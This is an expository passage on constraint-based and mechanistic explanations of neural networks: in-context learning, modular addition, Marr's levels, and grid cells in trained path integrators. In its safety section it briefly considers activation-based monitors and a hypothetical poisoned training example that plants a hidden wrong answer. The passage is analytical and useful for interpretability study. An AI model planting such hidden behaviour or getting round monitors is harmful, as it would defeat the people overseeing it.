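Rational analysis can also make quantitative predictions about an entire training run. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, does this for *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. They trained transformers on artificial mixtures of tasks and asked when the networks would rely on the particular tasks in the mixture.

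In one setting, each training sequence lists balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, each with its own mix of colours, and the network predicts the next ball. There are two sensible strategies. A *memorising* predictor infers which of the $D$ training urns the balls came from. A *generalising* predictor allows for any urn that could have been generated in the same way as the training urns.

For example, suppose training used only two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. After ten heads in a row, the memorising predictor gives another head a probability of 0.80, because it considers no coin more biased towards heads. The generalising predictor gives 0.92 if it starts by treating all biases as equally likely. The memorising predictor is better for the two training coins, but it will underestimate the probability of heads for a new coin that nearly always lands heads.

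Wurgaft and colleagues propose that a network's output is a weighted average of the two predictions, with weights $w_M$ and $w_G$ given by

$$\ln\frac{w_M}{w_G} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

$N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two strategies. Memorising is more complex when there are many tasks, because the network has to store them all. The first term favours memorising more strongly as training continues, while the second is a fixed penalty.

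As an invented example, suppose $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\Delta L = 0.1$ and the complexity term is 10. The memorising predictor then has under 1% of the weight after 2,500 steps, half after 10,000 and over 99% after 22,500, so the network generalises first and memorises later. Adding tasks makes each one harder to identify, so $\Delta L$ might fall to 0.07 while the complexity term rises to 15. The memorising predictor would then reach half the weight after about 46,000 steps.

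Researchers had already observed that networks can generalise and then lose the ability, and that training on more tasks makes them generalise. The formula explains both findings after the fact. It also gave a new prediction, that the time before the switch should grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and the trained networks showed this trend. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the weighted average predicts the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using the networks' weights.

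They calculated the two strategies and their losses from the tasks alone, but fitted three constants, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to the trained networks, which is few for so many predictions. The choice of the two strategies matters more, because the formula can only divide the weight between strategies that someone has already thought of. Both are easy to write down for urns, but for a model trained on Internet text, nobody can list the tasks in the data or describe the process that produced them.

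## What does a constraint explanation add to a mechanistic one?

*Modular addition* is a task small enough that we can write down every possible example. It works like addition on a 12-hour clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. In general, $a + b$ modulo $p$ is the remainder when we divide $a + b$ by $p$. Some researchers have examined the inner workings of networks trained on this task, and others have derived what such networks should look like, so we can compare the two kinds of explanation directly.

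### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon memorised the answers to the training pairs, so it got all of them right but failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

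The weights showed that the network places the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, counting from 0 up to 113 goes round $k$ times. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added numbers in three steps:

1. It represents $a$ by its coordinates on each circle, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It does the same for $b$.
2. It multiplies these coordinates to get the position of $a+b$. The cosine for $a+b$ is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines, and a similar rule gives the sine.
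3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ on each circle, adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For example, to add 3 and 5 modulo 7, we can put the numbers 0 to 6 on a circle, 51.4° apart. The number 3 is then at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. Using the cosines and sines of the two angles, the calculation is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°.

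The table shows the scores for the right answer and for wrong answers one, two or three places away from it.

| Frequency | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

On any one circle, some wrong answer comes close to the right one. With 113 numbers, the right answer leads by only 0.0015. Combining several circles helps because each puts different wrong answers near the right one.

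Nanda and colleagues checked their account by altering the network. Ten directions in the units' activity carry the five waves, a cosine and a sine for each. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (4.73).

They also used the mechanism to track training. The waves began to form after about 1,400 passes, but the test loss fell sharply only after about 9,400, when a penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the study to illustrate that mechanistic research can help explain how a network learns an algorithm as well as how it runs one.

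### Why waves?

Other weights could also give all the right answers, so Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training produces waves. Their answer depends on the *margin*, which is the right answer's smallest lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer across all examples. Multiplying all the weights by ten would increase the margin, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size.

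Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by increasing the correct answers' leads in score over the alternatives. If the builders penalise large weights, the best network gets the largest leads from weights of a given size. In 2019, Colin Wei and colleagues proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network with the lowest loss (its smallest lead, adjusted for the size of its weights) approaches the largest possible margin.

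In Morwani and colleagues' network, each unit adds a weight for $a$ to a weight for $b$, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer. They proved that if there are at least $4(p-1)$ units, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each unit's weights follow waves of a single frequency.
- All $(p-1)/2$ frequencies appear somewhere in the network.

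To see why each unit has one frequency, consider its average contribution to the right answer's lead, which is proportional to

$$\sum_{j \neq 0} \hat{u}(j)\,\hat{v}(j)\,\hat{w}(-j).$$

Here $\hat{u}(j)$, $\hat{v}(j)$ and $\hat{w}(-j)$ measure how strongly the unit's weights for $a$, for $b$ and for the answer follow the wave with frequency $j$. If a unit divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 times its original value, and each product of three strengths falls to 0.35 times its original value. The two products add up to 0.71 of the original contribution, so the unit contributes more when it uses one frequency.

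The table for modulo 7 shows why all the frequencies appear. On each circle, the right answer's average lead over the six wrong answers is 7/6, or about 1.17. Mixing the circles in different proportions can't change this average. The margin depends on the smallest lead, so it is largest when all the leads are equal, which happens only with equal amounts of all three waves.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that training includes every possible pair, that the units square their inputs, and that the penalty adds up the cubes of the units' sizes instead of the usual squares. With cubes, the penalty is the same whether one unit produces an output or eight units share it. Sharing it among eight would double the penalty if sizes were squared, so the proof that a network should use all the frequencies doesn't carry over to that case.

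Morwani and colleagues trained networks that met these conditions and found single-frequency units and margins close to the predicted maximum. The prediction also held approximately in networks with ordinary units and the ordinary penalty, which the proof does not cover. In those networks, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in a unit's weights.

Later work has explained more about the training itself. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks trained with a standard loss. It proves, for simplified units, that frequencies compete within each unit, and that the one that starts out strongest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the rest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from statistics of the training pairs. Those statistics have the same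 kind of cyclic symmetry as the co-occurrences of months, so waves are again the eigenvectors, and training changes each wave almost independently of the others.

Nanda and colleagues explain how their network uses waves to add two numbers. We could know every weight in that network and still not know whether the waves were an accident of its training run. Morwani and colleagues' derivation explains why we should expect networks trained in this way to use waves.

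### What the derivation leaves open

Nanda and colleagues' network used only five frequencies, although 56 were available and the theorem requires them all. *Neural collapse*, a more general theory of classifiers, also predicts that 113 answers will spread over 112 dimensions, the number that 56 waves would fill. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks trained on modular addition form two-dimensional circles instead.

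McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer and fixed input representations learn all the frequencies, as the theorem predicts. Networks that have more layers, or that also learn how to represent their inputs, learn only a few, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

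Constraints can explain why a few frequencies are enough. According to one theorem, six randomly chosen frequencies for arithmetic modulo 113 give the right answer a lead of more than 0.6 over every wrong answer, with at least 90% probability. For a modulus ten times as large, eight frequencies give a lead of more than 0.8. The number of frequencies should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in trained networks.

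The derivation also doesn't determine how a network combines its waves. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls Nanda and colleagues' method the "clock" and describes an alternative, the "pizza". A network that uses the pizza method takes the point halfway between $a$ and $b$ instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the halfway point between 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, which is half of their sum, 4. The sum of 6 and 10 is also 4 modulo 12, but their halfway point is in the opposite direction, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum modulo 12 have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

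The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The scores for the two methods are

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in a transformer that couldn't adjust its attention and found that the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle alone gave the right answer for 33% of pairs, but three together gave it for 91%, because different pairs are opposite on different circles.

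Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. They analysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, along with hundreds of their own. The inputs to the first layer's units formed the same flat disc in both supposed clocks and supposed pizzas, which is the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Networks that received the two numbers side by side instead formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), and the disc is a projection of this torus.

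Both groups could be partly right, because whether we say two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores of their two example networks depended on the distance between $a$ and $b$ to very different degrees. Networks with matching first layers can still differ in this way.

McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as using one abstract algorithm. It resembles the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Because 113 is prime, it has no factors to use this way, but waves can narrow down the answer similarly. At frequency 14, answers that are 8 apart lie almost at the same point on the circle, because 8 × 14 is 112, one less than 113. At frequency 35,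 the same two answers lie almost opposite each other. If Nanda and colleagues' five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 8 places away scores only 1.4.

McCracken and colleagues place this algorithm at Marr's computational level. By Marr's definitions, it belongs at the algorithmic level because it describes steps and representations, even if it leaves out many details. The function at the computational level is addition modulo $n$.

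### Is the derivation an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about what Marr's computational level contributes. Bechtel and Shagrir survey several views. Modular addition is a good test of these views because we have both the mechanism and the derivation.

Frances Egan regards the computational level as a mathematical theory that mainly specifies which function a system computes. For this network, that function is $a + b$ modulo 113, but a network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would compute the same function. Egan's view covers the "what" half of Marr's top level but leaves out the penalty on the weights, which Morwani and colleagues need to explain the waves.

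Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver think that computational descriptions are sketches of mechanisms, which researchers complete as they discover the parts. "The network adds by turning" is one such sketch. Nanda and colleagues completed it, but this left open why training produces waves. Piccinini and Craver could reply that training is itself a mechanism, and that the derivation is a sketch of it which He and colleagues have begun to complete. This reply is reasonable, but the theorem compares waves with every other possible set of weights, and a complete record of one training run wouldn't include that comparison.

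In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a stricter rule. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The rule works well for the clock and the pizza, because both formulas give the right answer and we have to look inside the network to find out which one describes it.

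The margin doesn't fit the rule, since no part of the network represents it. Kaplan and Craver are right that a model can predict something without explaining it. But we can also use Morwani and colleagues' derivation to work out how the weights would have differed if the task had been different. They applied the same method to a network that had to decide whether an even or odd number of certain inputs were −1. They predicted weights of equal size on those inputs and zero on the others, and trained networks had such weights. A derivation that correctly relates the weights to the task explains something about them, even though the margin isn't part of the network.

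Marc Lange argues that some explanations are not causal. For example, a mother with 23 strawberries can't divide them equally among three children without cutting any, no matter how she tries, because 3 doesn't divide 23. Morwani and colleagues' theorem has the same kind of necessity. Under its assumptions, no training method could find a network that had the largest margin but no waves. However, a particular network has waves only if training brought it close to the largest margin, and that part of the explanation is causal.

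Bechtel and Shagrir hold that each of Marr's levels contributes something the others don't. Their main example is the *neural integrator*, the group of brainstem cells that controls eye position. Position is the integral of velocity, which explains why these cells compute an integral, but not how they hold the eyes in place after the velocity signal stops. One proposal is that the cells sustain their activity by exciting one another. If this excitation is slightly too weak, the activity fades and the eyes drift back towards the centre. The mechanism explains why the eyes drift, but we need the computational level to see that the drift is an error.

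This view fits modular addition best. The network's calculation mirrors its task, as the integrator's does, because turning through two angles in succession has the same structure as adding two numbers modulo 113. But a memorised table would also give the correct sums, so the shared structure alone doesn't explain why the network uses rotations. The derivation also needs a limit on the size of the weights, which is closer to a resource constraint than to a fact about the environment.

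In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) define *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that Nanda and colleagues' study belongs to. They require its explanations to be about the model itself, to refer to things that really exist in it, to be causal and mechanistic, and to be falsifiable. The definition helps separate this field from others. Morwani and colleagues' derivation is falsifiable, but it falls outside the definition because it concerns a whole class of possible networks and identifies no steps in the operation of any one of them. If we explained only what the definition covers, we would leave out why training produced this mechanism and whether it would do so again.

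### Studying parts without a theory of the task

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood completely. They used a simulation of the 6502, a chip found in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording removed the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one of the games. Those transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, which one game happened to need in a way the others didn't. A researcher who found the same result in a brain might wrongly conclude that those parts were specialised for Donkey Kong. They also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and for patterns shared by many transistors.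 Jonas and Kording found plenty of structure, but it didn't show them how the chip processes information.

Their data were complete and nearly free of noise, so better recordings would not have helped. They lacked a theory of what the chip does with its inputs. Research on neural networks risks the same mistake, because there too it is easy to remove a unit and record which behaviour suffers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, 44 units share frequency 14, so removing one of them would remove only part of a wave. Removing whole frequencies was more informative, but the researchers first had to know that frequencies mattered.

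Modular multiplication shows how a theory of the task can help. Earlier researchers thought that networks trained on this task used a complicated mixture of all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the complexity came from analyzing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting with $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. We can therefore multiply two of these numbers by adding their exponents. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up $3^5$, which is 5. Sorting the numbers by exponent reveals a few clear frequencies, as in networks that add.

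A theory of the task can also be wrong. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Networks did prefer frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one of these alongside others that don't divide it. The units for both kinds behaved alike, so the researchers changed their theory.

Proposals for *multilevel interpretability*, which apply Marr's levels to trained networks, are meant to produce this kind of correction. According to McCracken and colleagues, one such proposal, by Martina Vilas and colleagues (2024), recommends looking for features that stay the same across levels and using findings at each level to limit the hypotheses at the others. Modular addition supports this advice, but it is an unusually favourable case because we know the task exactly and mathematicians worked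 out its structure long before anyone trained a network on it.

### Judging whether a model is safe

A constraint explanation can apply to a network whose weights nobody has inspected. Morwani and colleagues' theorem predicts the form of the weights from the task, the type of network and the penalty. The prediction seems to extend to different kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. People outside an AI company who can't inspect a model's weights could therefore use details of its data and training as evidence about what is inside. Those details couldn't certify that the model is safe, because any of the explanation's assumptions could be false for that model.

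A constraint explanation also gives us a reason to expect a feature to recur after retraining. Suppose a company monitors a model by reading a feature from its activations, such as whether the model represents a request as dangerous. When the company trains a new version, the monitor may stop working. If the feature follows from the data and the task, it should still exist in the new version, though perhaps in a different place. For example, networks that learn modular addition keep using waves, but a new random start can change the frequencies. A monitor tuned to frequency 14 would then have to be refitted. If the feature was an accident of the first training run, we have no reason to expect it in the new version.

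A constraint explanation also gives researchers who can inspect a model's internals better hypotheses about what to look for. In modular multiplication, for example, a simple mechanism looked like a complicated mix of frequencies until the numbers were put in the right order. Better hypotheses matter for safety because finding nothing is weak evidence if researchers searched for the wrong kind of representation.

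But a constraint explanation doesn't reveal the defects of an individual network. Suppose someone secretly adds training examples that teach a network to answer 0 when asked for 5 + 9. The network could still use waves for nearly every other pair, so a derivation from the intended task would describe it almost perfectly but miss the planted answer. Checking a model for hidden behaviour like this requires examining that model and its actual training data.

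Defects can also come from the way a network carries out its task. The pizza method is least reliable for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and we can't predict this from the fact that the network uses waves. Nanda and colleagues measured the waves during training and found that their network was already forming a general method while its test accuracy was still low. They couldn't have learned this from a theory of the finished network. Such measurements could reveal a dangerous ability before it shows up in tests, although Nanda and colleagues say theirs are specific to this task and can't predict when test accuracy will jump.

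We also can't use the derivation to find where to intervene in a finished network. It does suggest changes to training, because Nanda and colleagues' networks never learned to generalise without a penalty on the weights or some similar restriction. But to disable addition in a trained network, we need to know which ten directions carry the waves. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it has already released would also need to know where to intervene, and retraining with different constraints may take months.

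## How can a constraint explanation be tested?

Psychologists have argued for years about whether explanations of this kind can be wrong. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised *Bayesian models of cognition*, which explain what people do by showing that an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would do the same. They said researchers rarely measured the environment their models assumed and paid too little attention to how the mind works. A year later, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such models "just-so stories", arguing that researchers could change their assumptions after seeing the data until the model fitted.

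The criticism also applies beyond Bayesian models. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011), a commentary on Jones and Love's article, describes a more general tendency to call human judgments rational and optimal after the data have been collected.

Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that Jones and Love were attacking a position nobody held. They said that Bayesian researchers do study algorithms and the structure of the environment, and that they compare several models. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) objected that Bowers and Davis had not evaluated the Bayesian approach against specific alternatives. These replies may be fair to the field as a whole, but individual explanations can still be just-so stories, so we have to check each one separately.

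The one-weight denoiser shows how a constraint explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever weight we find. When the noise has variance 1, the best weight is $v/(v+1)$, where $v$ is the variance of the signal. Suppose we find a weight of 0.3. We could say that the signal's variance is 0.43, or keep the variance at 4 and say that the builders added a penalty of about $8.3a^2$. If the weight had been 0.6, a variance of 1.5 or a penalty of about $1.7a^2$ would have explained it just as well. Even a weight of 3 is ideal if the network's goal is to triple its input.

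If we can adjust the goal, the environment and the costs until they fit a weight, we could do the same for any other weight, so the fit doesn't explain why this weight has the value it does. The explanation is informative only if we know the signal's variance or the size of the penalty from a source other than the weight.

### Five tests

The simplest safeguard is to fix the goal, the environment and the costs, derive a number from them, and only then look at the network. A correct prediction is stronger evidence if we were unlikely to get it right by luck. Cao and Yamins borrow the philosopher Ronald Giere's example of the discovery of DNA's structure. Scientists knew enough about X-ray photographs to say that Watson and Crick's structure would produce the observed pattern of spots and that a very different structure probably wouldn't. If the prediction is wrong, we have made a mistake about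 the data, the loss, the class of networks or the training, but we don't yet know which.

We can also retrain the network in an altered environment. If the signal's variance explains the denoiser's weight, retraining on a weaker signal should produce a smaller weight. If the weight changes as predicted, it depends on the signal's variance. If it stays the same, either something else produces it or the environment still contains the same information in another form, as when the months still formed a circle after researchers deleted every pair of months. We can change a network's whole environment, but nobody can raise a child in a world of spiky surfaces, so tests of Marr's rules had to rely on pictures that briefly break them.

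Another test is to remove the constraint and train the network on the same task, for example by dropping a penalty on large weights or letting activity be negative. If the property the constraint is meant to explain disappears and the network still does the task equally well, the task alone can't explain the property. If the property survives, the constraint wasn't necessary, although it could still be one of several sufficient causes. We learn less if the network can no longer do the task, since failed training could also explain why the property disappeared.

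A constraint explanation should also be tested against rival constraints that predict the same thing. For example, the denoiser's weight of about 0.5 could have been caused by the weak signal, the penalty or stopping training after ten steps. We could train again without noise to narrow these down. If the weak signal was the cause, the weight should now be 1. The other two causes would each give 0.57, so we would have to train for longer to tell them apart. An explanation passes if it is right where a rival is wrong. Until we find such a case, the correct predictions they share don't favour either. The dispute over locality in image generators made progress when researchers added a faint letter to the photographs, because only one side's theory predicted the result.

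The last test of whether the network uses the predicted representation is to change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match, as researchers did with the Othello board. If it doesn't, the derivation may still have correctly predicted the representation, but we can no longer say that the network has it because the task requires it.

### Cells that fire on a lattice

Grid cells are a good case for these tests because researchers have argued over them in detail and have measurements from both brains and networks. Torkel Hafting and colleagues described these cells in rats in 2005. A grid cell fires whenever the animal is near any corner in an imaginary tiling of the floor by equilateral triangles, so the places where it fires form a hexagonal lattice. In a neighbouring part of the brain, *place cells* typically fire at one spot or a few irregularly spaced ones.

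Grid cells come in groups called *modules*. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the floor. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings. Some related cells fire only when the animal is at a lattice point and facing a particular direction.

Most researchers think that grid cells help with *path integration*, keeping track of your position by adding up your movements. People do this when they cross a dark room by counting their steps. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why grid cells suit the task. With one place cell for each position, the current cell and the next step determine which cell should fire next, but the brain needs as many cells as there are positions. Cells that fire in several irregular places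 can encode more positions by their combinations. But the same step then leads to different cells in different places, and the brain has to learn each case.

Modules avoid both problems. On a line, for example, one module could have three cells and repeat every three steps, and another could have five cells and repeat every five. Together, these eight cells distinguish 15 positions, whereas eight place cells distinguish eight. A step to the right moves the activity to the next cell in each module, wherever the animal is.

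In 2018, two groups reported that trained networks develop units resembling the grid cells found in animals. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to turn a sequence of movements into a sequence of positions. Some units became active at positions that formed a lattice, though the lattice was often square rather than hexagonal. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind found hexagonal patterns in a larger network. These results suggested that a system that has to track its position will develop grid cells, which would explain why animals have them. But other researchers later found Banino and colleagues' patterns hard to distinguish from smoothed random noise.

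### Which targets should produce a lattice?

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) used the theory of pattern formation, which explains how regular patterns arise from simple interactions, to try to work out when lattices should appear. Their networks had to output the activity of a set of artificial place cells, and the shape of these targets was crucial. Each target had a *centre-surround* pattern, with high activity at one spot and a ring of reduced activity around it. Researchers can make this pattern by subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow one.

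Any pattern of activity across the floor is a sum of waves. The strength of a wave with frequency $k$ in such a target is

$$\hat f(k) = A\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - B\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}.$$

The narrow Gaussian has width $\sigma_E$ and total $A$, and the wide one has width $\sigma_I$ and total $B$, with both totals summed over the whole floor. In a simplified version of training, the waves with the largest $\hat f(k)^2$ grow fastest in the network's units. Suppose $\sigma_E = 1$ and $\sigma_I = 2$.

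- Without the wide Gaussian, $\hat f$ is largest at $k = 0$. A wave with frequency 0 is the same everywhere, so there is no lattice.
- If the two Gaussians have equal totals, they cancel at $k = 0$. The strongest wave then has a length of about 6.5 times the width of the narrow Gaussian, and a lattice can form.
- If they have equal heights, the wide one has four times the total. $\hat f(0)^2$ is then 9 if $A$ is 1, while no wave short enough to form a lattice exceeds 0.09. Again there is no lattice.

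Waves of the favoured length can run in any direction. If units can't have negative activity, three waves at 60° to one another have an advantage, because cutting off the negative parts makes each pair of waves strengthen the third. Their sum peaks at the points of a hexagonal lattice. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists non-negative activity and centre-surround targets as conditions for hexagonal grid cells.

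### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often path integration leads to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the network type, training method and targets. They favoured settings that had produced lattices before, and they counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit's pattern scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry.

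Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed lattices. Lattices appeared only with particular versions of centre-surround targets, and never when the targets were simple coordinates or plain Gaussians.

Schaeffer and colleagues report that Sorscher and colleagues' papers described subtracting Gaussians of equal height, but that their code used a *difference of softmaxes*. A softmax rescales the target cells' activities to add up to 1, which gives the two Gaussians equal totals. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the targets described in the papers, no lattices appeared.

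This result counts against the original claim more than against the theory, since the formula also implies that Gaussians of equal height won't produce a lattice. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) make a similar defence in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, saying that hexagonal grid cells emerge robustly when their earlier theory predicts they will, and don't when it predicts they won't.

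This defence is only partly successful. Schaeffer and colleagues found no lattices outside the range of targets where the theory allows them, as predicted. Within that range, most networks should have formed lattices, but most had patterns no more regular than smoothed noise. In their closest search of the range, only one of 1,086 networks did as well as networks trained on a difference of softmaxes, and two others with the same settings as that one but different random starts did not. The theory therefore passes as an account of what lattices require, but meeting its conditions doesn't guarantee lattices in real training runs.

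Neither group predicted grid cells, since biologists had known about them for more than a decade. Schaeffer and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone would have predicted them from trained networks. Hand-built models of path integration have a better record of prediction. In 1997, before the discovery, Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton described a circuit that encoded space periodically, though with square lattices. Later models of this kind predicted that the relations between grid cells would stay the same across environments and states such as sleep, and recordings confirmed this.

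### Changing the targets

A network's targets are part of its training data, and therefore part of its environment. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the target patterns wider, the spacing of the lattice increased. This supports the theory, in which the favoured wavelength is proportional to the width. But it also means that the researchers' choice of target, rather than the task, determines the spacing. Almost every network had only one spacing, whereas animals have several, each about 1.4 times the next smaller one.

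Real place cells fire over areas of different sizes, and many fire in more than one place. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave their training targets this variety, the networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the lattices disappeared. So the claim fails when the targets are more like real place cells. Dorrell and Whittington consider this failure more serious than the need for finely tuned settings, since a brain might happen to use the right settings. Measurements of place cells don't show the ring of reduced activity that the theory requires.

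These experiments also remove a constraint while keeping the task. Networks trained on plain coordinates still have to integrate their movements, and they do it well without lattices, so path integration alone doesn't explain the lattices.

We can also do the reverse and keep the targets but drop path integration. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) reports that a network trained on still patterns of place-cell activity, with no movement to track, also develops hexagonal grid cells. According to Dorrell and Whittington, lattices that arise without path integration fall into two groups, rotated by about 30° relative to each other, while the lattices in a real module all point the same way. When researchers add path integration to the same targets, the lattices line up. Path integration therefore explains the alignment of grid cells rather than their hexagonal shape.

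### Rivals to path integration

The main rival explanation is that grid cells are simply an efficient way to encode position. Lattices can appear in networks that don't integrate movement, which supports this view. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) describes square lattices in a memoryless network that navigated by sight. Whether they appeared depended strongly on the size of the training steps, which is hard to connect with anything an animal needs.

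Dorrell and Whittington compared the two explanations by working out the best code under each. They assumed that activity can't be negative and has a fixed total strength, and that there are too few cells to give each position its own. They also varied how the objective rewards a code for telling positions apart. A *linear* objective keeps rewarding the code for separating two positions further, even when they are already easy to distinguish. A *nonlinear* objective stops rewarding this once they are far enough apart, so the code improves most by separating positions that are still hard to distinguish.

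| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| Encode position only | Place cells with one field | Cells with several irregular fields |
| Encode position and allow path integration | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the combination in the bottom right produces what animals have. Efficiency alone never leads to grid cells here because their regularity is wasteful. A grid cell fires in the same way at any two points one lattice spacing apart, and so does every other cell in its module, so the module can't distinguish those points. A code with irregular fields avoids this problem. It would be odd for a brain to use the less efficient code unless its regularity helped with something else, such as path integration.

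The table also explains why Sorscher and colleagues' networks had only one module, since their objective is effectively linear. The table's results also depend on a resource constraint, the number of cells. If there are more cells than positions, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases.

Accurate predictions of brain activity also seemed to support the trained networks. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues found that networks trained on centre-surround targets could predict recordings from the part of a mouse's brain that contains grid cells almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Cao and Yamins similarly treat accurate predictions in vision as evidence for the task. But Nayebi's networks contained few grid cells and only one spacing, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked for another reason for the match. They found that the networks that predicted best were those whose activity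 varied in the most dimensions, which gives a fitted formula more independent signals to combine. They caution that this is only a correlation across a small set of designs, but anyone who relies on such predictions should still rule out this explanation.

### Removing the grid cells

If grid cells exist for path integration, disrupting them should disrupt path integration. In 2018, Mariana Gil and colleagues tested this in mice by removing one type of receptor from a region that includes the grid cells. The grid cells' patterns broke down, while other cells that respond to location remained intact, and the mice became worse at tasks that require path integration.

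The trained networks fail the same test. Dorrell and Whittington report that researchers found *band cells*, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor, in standard networks of this kind, and that these cells seem to do the path integration. The networks could still track their position without their grid cells. In 2025, Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained that the network splits movement across the floor into two directions and tracks each with its own ring of cells. The grid cells then form from the bands because training on the centre-surround targets favours lattices.

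The lattices in these networks therefore seem to be a by-product of the targets, even though they look like the ones in mice. In the brain, path integration probably relies on the cells that respond to both lattice position and direction. In the leading model, each grid cell excites partner cells that share its lattice and fire for movement in a particular direction, and each partner excites the grid cell one step further in that direction. Connections estimated from recordings follow this pattern, but no one has yet reported a trained network that uses it.

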